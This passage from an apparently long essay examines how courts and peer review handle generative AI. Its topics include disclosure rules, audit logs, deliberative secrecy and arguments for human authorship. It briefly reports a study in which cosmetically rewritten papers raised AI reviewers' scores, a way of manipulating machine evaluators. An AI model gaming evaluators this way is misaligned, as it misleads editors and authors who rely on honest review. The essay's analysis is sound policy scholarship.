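Chubut's directives for its courts also belong here, although people often describe them as stricter. The province's high court approved them in April 2025, two months before Judge Richeri convicted Payalef. Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025) accepts that a model may help with ideas or drafts but forbids delegating decisions. It requires human supervision of every AI response before and after its use, and trained professionals must review all output before it enters a case. No provision requires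 a judge to keep prompts or inform the parties, although Giammalva Bonfigli lists traceability among the directives' requirements, and the Esquel chamber, whose annulment the high court later reversed, faulted Richeri for leaving no trace of his AI use. Richeri plainly broke the duty to review the output, but he probably broke no duty in the directives to keep a record. Dergarabedian (2026), in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría*, reports that Argentina's rules vary widely between provinces and include no clear rules on auditing.

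The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) requires Colombian judges and court staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tools they used and how. California only asks judges to consider disclosure when a model creates content for the public. UNESCO's draft guidelines go further and recommend that judges put a chatbot's text in quotation marks and cite it. That would suit a copied paragraph but would be hard to apply to a draft that a judge had revised many times.

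In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must log its use automatically. Menna Barreto (2026), in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*, concludes that judges have no duty to tell the parties. The log is for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The resolution of the National Council of Justice (CNJ) that sets these rules also calls for the systems courts buy to offer the option of deleting prompts or not storing them. An auditor might therefore learn that a judge used a model on a ruling without learning what the judge asked it.

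Courts can demand an account of AI use in a particular case. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, people who appear before the Caribbean Court of Justice need not declare AI use in every case, but if the court asks, they must disclose it and explain how they checked the output. The Connecticut order for the prompts in the Shell case worked in a similar way. Colombia's Constitutional Court called a judge to testify about ChatGPT. But such demands usually follow a suspicion, and by then the records may no longer exist.

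| Answer | Example | Who learns of the use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | New Zealand's judges | Nobody outside the court | Only mistakes reveal it |
| Declaration | Colombia's judges | The parties and the public | Doesn't show that anyone checked the output |
| Kept record | Brazil's courts | The court's own auditors | Parties may never know |
| Production on demand | Caribbean Court of Justice, for court users | Whoever has the power to ask | Depends on suspicion and on surviving records |

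The CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) both call for clear documentation of any AI use in judicial decision-making and give the parties a right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped produce.

### What a party can do with the information

The best argument for disclosure is that it helps a losing party find omissions, which are hard to spot. The party has a few weeks to decide whether to appeal and a limited budget for checking the judgment. If the judge declares that a model summarised the depositions, the party's lawyer can compare the summary with the testimony and look for a missing witness. Without the declaration, she has no particular reason to start there.

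It is less certain that disclosure helps people find invented material sooner. Mississippi's lawyers reported the false plaintiffs within two days without knowing that a clerk had used Perplexity. A declaration of AI use would have helped more with the replacement order, because it might have prompted someone to check every remaining citation, including the one to the invented *Cousins* decision.

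Secrecy also harms courts. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse found that a Quebec decision cited case law that does not exist, and the public could only guess whether AI was the cause. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the discovery helped create a sense of urgency about the guidelines Quebec's courts issued in September. A working group of the New York City Bar Association has argued that disclosure would make judges accountable for using AI, let the parties object to improper uses and help appeal courts. It recommended seriously considering a disclosure duty in the rules of judicial ethics.

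### Why courts keep deliberation secret

Secrecy of deliberation protects a judge's conversations with colleagues and staff, her notes and her early drafts. It lets a clerk say a draft is wrong and a judge try out a bad idea, and it stops the losing side from reopening the case by attacking how she reached her decision. The Supreme Court of Victoria relied on this principle when it told the commission that the law protects work between judges and their associates, and that each judge may decide how to organise that work.

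The prospect of publicity doesn't affect a chatbot's answers, so part of this reasoning doesn't apply to it. But a judge who expects the parties to read her prompts may hesitate to ask a naive question about patent law or to test the case for a party she has provisionally decided against. The commission heard that Victorian judges were already worried about their searches and prompts becoming known. This is a good reason not to publish prompts, but a weak reason to hide that a model wrote the first draft, since disclosing that reveals nothing about the judge's doubts.

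A related objection is that judges lose independence if they must account for their sources. Suppose a model recommends damages of $750,000 and the judge awards $250,000. If the parties saw the recommendation, the plaintiff would demand an explanation of the gap, and some judges would move towards the model's figure to avoid giving one. The CEPEJ guidelines say that judges need not specifically justify departing from an AI proposal. That would remove the formal duty to explain, but departing from the proposal would still be awkward.

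Judicial independence can also be an argument for openness about AI use. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss AI's effects on judging in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association. Piñeiro Vilas would widen judicial independence to include "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form her own view. A judge who has drifted into adopting whatever the tool suggests has lost that ability, and complete secrecy about its use makes the loss hard for anyone to notice.

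The Supreme Court of Victoria told the commission that it would not support a disclosure duty for supportive uses, because its reasons "stand on their own" and an appeal can correct errors in them. Disclosure could also invite appeals, because a party who has already lost can easily add another ground. Judge Rodriguez was criticised on appeal after speaking openly about his methods, which may discourage other judges from doing the same. Appeal courts can reduce this risk by holding, as Chubut's high court did, that using a model does not by itself void a judgment. Colombia would be a good place to measure the effect of disclosure on appeals, since its disclosure duty dates from December 2024.

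The last objection is that a declaration proves very little. A judge can truthfully write "I used a language model and reviewed its output" after a one-minute review. If most judges come to use such tools, the sentence may appear in nearly every judgment, and lawyers will stop reading it. A specific declaration, such as "A model prepared the chronology in paragraphs 4 to 19", is more useful because the reader learns what to check, but it doesn't show whether the judge checked it.

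### Whether experts and reviewers can claim the same secrecy

Judges deliberate in secret, but they serve neither side, they publish reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. An expert witness, by contrast, is chosen and paid by one side, so the safety of admitting her opinion depends in large part on the opponent's right to ask how she reached it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British judge has now told experts to be open about AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council.

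Peer reviewers have a better claim to some secrecy. Anonymity protects them from authors who might later review their papers or sit on a hiring committee, and a reviewer's prompts could reveal who she is. But the editor already knows her name and has the manuscript, so the reviewer can give the editor her exchanges with a model, as ICLR will require for its next conference, without revealing her identity to the authors. Unlike ICML's hidden marker, those exchanges would show what she had asked the model to do.

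### Verifiable control

Giammalva Bonfigli argues that courts should ask whether anyone can confirm that the judge critically checked the text, rather than who typed it. He applies this test to drafts by clerks and by programs alike, and admits that the evidence is indirect even when a clerk wrote the draft. The ruling may fit the court's earlier decisions and the facts in the file, it may contain no gross errors, and the judge may be able to explain her reasoning aloud if asked. Each of these makes it more likely that she read every argument, but none proves it.

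For language models he proposes five safeguards:

1. The court keeps a log of the tool, the questions and the answers.
2. The judge verifies the content, especially citations, before using it.
3. She declares that she has reviewed the text and adopts it as her own reasoning.
4. The parties learn that AI helped.
5. Personal data are anonymised before they go to an outside system.

In his account, the declaration shows who must answer if the checking failed, but not that the checking worked. Montalbán Losada and colleagues describe the challenge under Spain's 2026 instruction to judges as preserving their "intellectual authorship" of decisions. The two ideas are compatible, since a judge can be the intellectual author of a ruling she did not type. Giammalva Bonfigli adds that others must be able to tell whether she is.

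His example of a working system is Prometea, which prosecutors in Buenos Aires have used since 2017 to suggest outcomes in repetitive cases. It runs on state servers, its predictions are traceable, and officials can change each suggestion. In tests it reached 96 percent accuracy after human review and let the office handle 1,000 files in 45 days instead of 174. Those figures are evidence that the combined system worked, but not that officials reviewed the suggestions closely. If the suggestions were usually right, an official who approved all of them unread would score nearly as well. Giammalva Bonfigli also acknowledges that Prometea picks from a fixed list of outcomes, which makes it much easier to audit than a program that writes open text.

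A judge who had a model draft her ruling and kept no record, but can explain every paragraph aloud, has probably given the parties what they were entitled to, because she understands the reasons and holds them. She still fails Giammalva Bonfigli's criterion, since he treats traceability as necessary, though not sufficient. Annulling her judgment on that ground would be harsh. The losing party would get a new hearing because of a missing file, while a judge who kept perfect logs and read nothing might avoid annulment.

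Her explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks. She may have studied the draft only after someone challenged it. The Canadian judges in *Teskey* had a similar suspicion about reasons written long after a verdict. She can explain the paragraphs in the ruling, but not the email that the model left out, which she may never have seen. In most systems, nobody may question her the way the other side could question an expert. It seems more sensible to make keeping the record a professional duty, discipline judges who ignore it, and leave the judgment standing unless there is other evidence that she did not decide the case herself.

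### A dated note, written first

A short note could help others check whether a judge decided before she consulted a model. For example, the judge with the 300-page dismissal file reads the depositions and emails, and on Monday afternoon she writes: "Deny summary judgment. Three emails (listed by date) would let a jury infer age bias. The restructuring plan is dated after the dismissal." She saves the note in the court's document system, which stamps the time and keeps every version. On Tuesday morning she opens the drafting tool, which logs her first prompt.

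The two timestamps show that she had the outcome and two grounds before she first used that tool on the case. If the published ruling has a third ground, such as the company's failure to follow its own dismissal procedure, the note shows that it came later. She may properly adopt it, but she and any auditor know that its paragraph needs the most scrutiny. A note like this would have given Colombia's Constitutional Court evidence beyond the judge's word that he had decided before he opened ChatGPT.

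The note does not show that she read the whole file, since she could have taken both grounds from the manager's written argument. It also does not record how she checked the draft on Tuesday.

A judge could easily fake the note. She could copy a chatbot's answer from her own phone, have a clerk write it, or keep it so vague ("deny, facts disputed") that it would fit any reasons. She could also file two notes with opposite outcomes and later point to the convenient one. The court can prevent backdating by timestamping notes, find contradictory notes by keeping every version, and rule out vague ones by requiring citations to particular documents. No system can detect a chatbot used on a private phone. But a judge who fakes a note has to deceive her court deliberately, whereas one who drifts into signing drafts may never notice that she has stopped deciding cases herself.

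Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, already works in an order that leaves better evidence of his own judgment. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, he finishes writing a judgment before he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks for inconsistencies. If he saves the version he uploaded, anyone allowed to see it can compare it line by line with the published text. A judge who has the model write the first draft has no such version, so the note is the closest substitute.

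Filing the note may also make a judge reluctant to change her view when the draft exposes a real flaw, leaving her anchored to her own view instead of the machine's. She should be free to file a second note to explain what changed her mind. Courts could seal both notes and open them only for a disciplinary inquiry, or for an appeal court that has strong evidence of delegation, much as US courts limit questions about an official's reasoning.

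## The arguments for a human author, premise by premise

Good records could prove who read a case file, who decided the case and who wrote the reasons, but whether an institution should insist on a human writer depends on why a person has to do the work. Judges, philosophers and conference organisers mostly rely on arguments about accuracy, accountability, being heard, thinking by writing, and variety of judgment. Some of these arguments justify requiring only a human decider, who reaches the conclusion, or a human checker, who tests the text before it goes out, and not a human writer, who composes it.

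### Accuracy

1. Language models produce false statements in plausible form.
2. People rely on judgments, reviews, marks and expert reports being true.
3. A person who writes the text makes fewer errors than a person who checks a model's text.
4. So a person should write it.

Premise 3 may already be false for some tasks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people err too. In the largest GCSE marking test, the best model agreed with qualified examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. The law professor Aziz Huq argues more generally in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a flawed machine decision is a reason to demand a better machine, not necessarily a person.

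Judge Schlegel told the ABA Journal that a lawyer's mistake leads to a sanction, while a judge's mistake "becomes the law". That is a reason to prevent mistakes in judgments from every source, including the judge. A better reply to Huq is that catching the remaining errors takes a careful reader, and courts may not have one. Ehrlich (2026) points out in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that the caseload pressure that makes AI drafts attractive also leaves less time to verify them. An AI label may also affect the person checking. The Social Science Research Council summarises an experiment in which education experts revised a deliberately harsh score. Their revised marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating when the score was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human.

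Error rates measured on honest material can also mislead. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite research papers without changing the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Polished prose probably sways human reviewers as well, but any author can easily repeat this against a known model. The researchers also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from machine-written reviews. This is weaker evidence, because area chairs base their recommendations partly on the reviews, so the decisions don't independently test which scores were right.

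Accuracy is therefore a reason to have a human check the draft, as long as checking removes more errors than it adds. It is a reason to have a human write the draft only where premise 3 holds, and nobody has shown that premise 3 holds generally.

### Accountability

1. When a judgment or report goes wrong, somebody must be able to question, discipline or remove whoever is responsible.
2. Nobody can do that to a program.
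3. So the responsible person must be human, and must have written the text.

The conclusion adds a requirement that the premises do not support. A lawyer who signs a court paper under Rule 11 is responsible for it even if a junior colleague drafted it, so the court already has someone to punish.

A signature may not supply the right person, though. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, doubts that a human signature or a power to override is enough. She cites Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people whose main job is to absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals would have put referees close to that position. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state wanted a tool to analyse the transcript and evidence and recommend an outcome, cutting the work on a ruling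 from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the recommendation, but if the referee revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. A referee could sign two hundred recommendations a week this way while controlling very few of them.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) argues against replacing an appeal judge with a program. He says that a judge considers what the law requires, commits herself to a result and answers for it to the party who lost. He thinks this has value beyond giving the loser someone to blame, even when the loser is sure that the judge was wrong. He accepts that people also answer for designing and adopting an AI judge, but they answer for the system in general and not for the particular decision. A judge who weighs a case and then adopts a machine's draft has made the commitment he describes,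 so his argument requires a human decider with real control but does not settle who drafts the decision.

### Being heard

1. A court owes each party the attention of somebody who can understand her arguments and respond to them. Journals owe authors something similar, and universities owe it to candidates.
2. A program cannot give that kind of attention.
3. A person who signs a program's draft has not given it either.
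4. So a person must write the text.

Tasioulas illustrates the first premise with a passage from Plato in which slave doctors rush from patient to patient and prescribe by trial and error, without listening or explaining. The free doctor questions the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas thinks a trial should resemble the free doctor's relationship with the patient, with both sides reasoning about the same rules. Susienka argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what the sentence means for that particular life, even if a program would have chosen the same sentence.

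Huq doubts that any of this amounts to a general right to a human decision. The law professor Cary Coglianese quotes him at length in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. In a crowded welfare or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank you in minutes, discuss your flaws in public and perhaps dislike you. An impersonal program might do less harm to your dignity. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human official will fade as people get used to machines.

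Tasioulas concedes that judges often fall short, but replies that human judging at least keeps open the possibility of doing better, which is little comfort to a claimant whose hearing lasts five minutes. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Susienka claims the right only for some high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to settle which, while Huq allows that machines may do worse where a decision involves fundamental choices of value. Consent is a further complication. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English courts should enforce an autonomous program's ruling on a construction dispute when both sides had chosen the program. He treats adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, so better technology would not remove his doubt.

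Premise 3 is the weak one here. A judge who has read the file, considered each side's arguments and then adopted a draft has given the parties her attention. Tasioulas adds that the stated reasons should have helped to produce the decision, and calls a justification that played no part in it "fool's gold". A judge who gives a model only the outcome and signs the grounds it returns publishes reasons that played no such part. Judges can also publish such reasons without a model, as those swayed by sympathy in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment apparently did.

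### What people rate as fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans about a man who loses a dispute over a camera, a request for bail or a plea for a lighter sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale.

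In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between human and machine judges. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human who offered neither. Participants seem to have favoured human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they thought a human could better understand the man's perspective.

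Preferences also depend on the question asked. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which over 60 percent of participants chose an algorithm to decide, yet people rated human decisions more favourably.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found across two experiments with 7,651 participants that the fairness gap closed when a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad procedure look legitimate.

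Fairness ratings are a poor guide to what a court owes a litigant, since a nearly empty review satisfied most people. The experiments also used hypothetical cases and varied who decided them, so they don't show whether people mind who wrote the reasons.

### Thinking by writing

1. Writing out the reasons for a conclusion sometimes shows that the conclusion is wrong.
2. Editing a finished draft shows this less often.
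3. A person with a duty to judge should use the method that catches more bad conclusions.
4. So she should write the reasons herself.

Unlike the others, this argument directly supports having a human writer. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case", although his own procedure lets a model draft once the court has set its position. He apparently expects the struggle to come before the drafting.

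Editing a text may serve the same purpose as writing it, and sometimes serve it better, because people criticise a stranger's text more freely than their own. Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, describes a court in Riverside that sends the parties a tentative opinion a month or two before oral argument. The judges sometimes discuss it as though none of them had helped to draft it, probably because a research attorney wrote it. The lawyers then attack it. Ehrlich would let a model write such drafts, provided the court disclosed this and asked counsel what the analysis had got wrong.

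The Riverside procedure is a good substitute for writing, but much of its value comes from the lawyers, who know their own case and will notice a missing argument. A judge reviewing a draft in private doesn't have their help.

Ehrlich also raises a problem for his own proposal. He thinks models lack conscience, by which he means the discomfort that makes a judge look for another lawful answer when the rules lead to an unacceptable result. In Posner and Saran's damages case, many judges avoided capping the injured woman's award, but GPT-5 did not. A judge who had to write the paragraph denying the woman the money might hesitate, whereas a smooth draft makes the result look inevitable. Other judges would feel the same discomfort from reading the file.

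Premise 2 is an empirical claim that no one has tested directly. Researchers could test it in the planted-fault experiment described earlier by adding a group that writes its own reasons and counting how often each group abandons its provisional result.

### Independence and variety

1. Courts and journals use several judges or reviewers so that one person's mistake does not settle the matter.
2. This works only if their mistakes differ.
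3. People who rely on one model tend to make the same mistakes.
4. So each of them should judge without it.

If each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in a proof and they work independently, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on a model that misses it 20 percent of the time, each reviewer does better, but the panel misses the flaw 20 percent of the time, about seven times as often. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They proved that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. The reviewer example is extreme, since reviewers who add their own reading to the model's would do better.

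*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) has the best measurement so far of how much reviews of the same paper overlap. Gusev used a language model to list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. For example, if one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20 percent. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Over the same period, the average number of problems that a third review raised and the other two did not fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

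In those two years, reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. The detector does not seem to create this gap, because when Gusev applied it to reviews from before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring ones did not overlap noticeably more than the rest. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, perhaps because some of those reviewers had used a model without being detected.

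Gusev also had a model polish pairs of old human reviews, which raised their overlap by 0.5 points. Having it rewrite each review from an outline of the review's own points raised overlap by 0.9. Letting a model write the sentences therefore reduces variety only a little if the reviewer supplies the criticisms. The loss comes mostly from letting the model decide what is wrong with the paper, so the argument supports requiring reviewers to decide that independently. (Gusev supplied the idea and the outlines for his own paper, and two models wrote all of its text.)

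Several findings make the trend look less alarming. ICML's randomised trial found that assistance had no effect on average scores, and *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) also found no significant change in them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that fully machine-written reviews were poor at separating strong papers from weak ones, but that people working with a model kept some of that ability. Overlap may also be good if two reviewers both find a real flaw, and Gusev's measure does not distinguish this from a shared mistake. Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of too much agreement depends on the level one treats as normal. Seungone Kim and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found by a different measure that about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms of papers in Nature-family journals matched another's.

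Journals want reviewers to notice different things, but courts want similar cases to end the same way, and binding precedent exists to produce that agreement. Precedent is public and a party can argue against it, whereas a model's leaning is neither published nor open to appeal. An appeal court that uses the same model may also share its leaning. The model's maker gains influence that nobody voted for. Ehrlich suggests, without having measured it, that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok might analyse a legal question differently because Grok trains on Elon Musk's posts. The damages case is firmer evidence, because two successive OpenAI models treated the cap differently. If most judges in a state used one company's tool, a change of model like that could alter thousands of awards without any change in the law.

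### The case for delegation

1. Many people wait years for a decision or never get one.
2. Judges spend much of their time on repetitive reading and writing.
3. A model can do much of that work faster, at lower cost and more consistently.
4. So courts should hand that work over.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Sir Robert Buckland, a British politician and lawyer, notes that the Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 cases outstanding. He adds that AI could make justice accessible to people who cannot afford lawyers. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes judges who read files of hundreds of pages that differ in a few details and then write almost identical judgments. It also cites a study in which, when AI was involved, Black participants rated courts' legitimacy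 and fairness higher than White and Hispanic participants did, perhaps because they saw AI as a check on biased judges.

On consistency, Tasioulas recounts the argument of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that human judgment is noisy. Some judges are harsher than others, and the same judge may be harsher after her football team loses. A program can remove much of that variation, but it will repeat any error in every similar case.

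How much time delegation saves depends on which work the judge hands over. Suppose a judge spends four hours reading and deciding a case and two hours writing the ruling. A model that drafts instantly saves at most a third of that time, minus the time the judge spends checking the draft. The rise in resolved cases in Pakistan's trial is consistent with a useful but limited gain. Nevada's target of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes would require the referee to give up nearly all the reading as well. The largest savings therefore come from delegating the reading and deciding, which, under the argument from being heard, the judge must do personally.

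Ehrlich would rely on models where settled rules fit established facts, and on people where values conflict. This division is sensible, but he admits that a routine case can turn out to need conscience, and someone has to read the file to notice. A litigant who never gets a hearing receives no attention either, so a quick and openly machine-made decision may be better for small claims that would otherwise go undecided.

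### Three test cases

Each test case assumes a flawless text, in which the facts match the evidence and the reasons support the result. In the first, a judge reads the file and the draft and agrees with the draft. In the second, she signs the draft without reading it. In the third, an expert witness has a model that is better than she is.

| Argument | Human role it supports | Read and agreed | Signed unread | Model better than the expert |
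|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checker, while checking helps | No objection | No objection to this text | Favours the model |
| Accountability | Decider with real control | Satisfied | The court can punish her, but she cannot explain the ruling | Satisfied if she discloses whose conclusion it is |
| Being heard | Decider who studied the material | Satisfied | Breached | Hardly applies |
| Thinking by writing | Writer | A lost chance to test her view | Breached | Writing would not give her the model's skill |
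| Variety | Independent decider | Harmless once, risky as a habit | Lost | Lost if both sides use the same model |
| Delegation | Decider, where the stakes justify the cost | Approves | Approves the result, at best | Approves |

Suppose the judge has read the file in the age-discrimination case, then reads a flawless AI draft denying summary judgment and agrees with it. Only the argument from writing counts against her using the draft, and only mildly. She could not have known beforehand that the draft would be flawless, so a habit of writing her own rulings might still protect later litigants. The conclusion changes if she read the draft but not the 300-page file, because she could not then tell this draft from an equally fluent one that left out an important email, and she would have heard the manager's case only in the model's version.

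The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, holds that only the result matters. On that view, the manager lost nothing when the judge signed the machine's draft unread, since she received the right ruling for good reasons. But by signing, the judge falsely told her that a judge had considered her case. The court could avoid deceiving her by labelling the ruling as a machine's, but she would still lack the judge's decision that the law promised her, much as the dockers lacked the board's. If a legislature openly authorised machine rulings in such cases, that legal complaint would disappear too, leaving only the moral disagreement between Huq and Susienka.

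**An expert's model may be more accurate than she is.** Suppose a radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 85 percent of the time and her model does so 95 percent of the time. If she overrules the model whenever they disagree, the court gets readings that are correct 85 percent of the time. Her checking makes the readings less accurate unless she can tell which disagreements are the model's mistakes.

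An expert witness in radiology who disagrees with a model's reading of a scan can report what the model concluded, its tested error rate on such scans, and how and why she would have read this one differently. Her opinion that the model is reliable is then her own, and she can defend it under questioning. She should not sign the model's reading as her own clinical judgment, because that hides the disagreement, which the other side would most want to ask about. If the opposing radiologist consulted the same model, the two experts' agreement adds almost no evidence, and the court will not know that unless both disclose that they used it. A judge cannot similarly report that a better model would dismiss the claim, because the parties are entitled to her decision and not to a forecast of the correct one.
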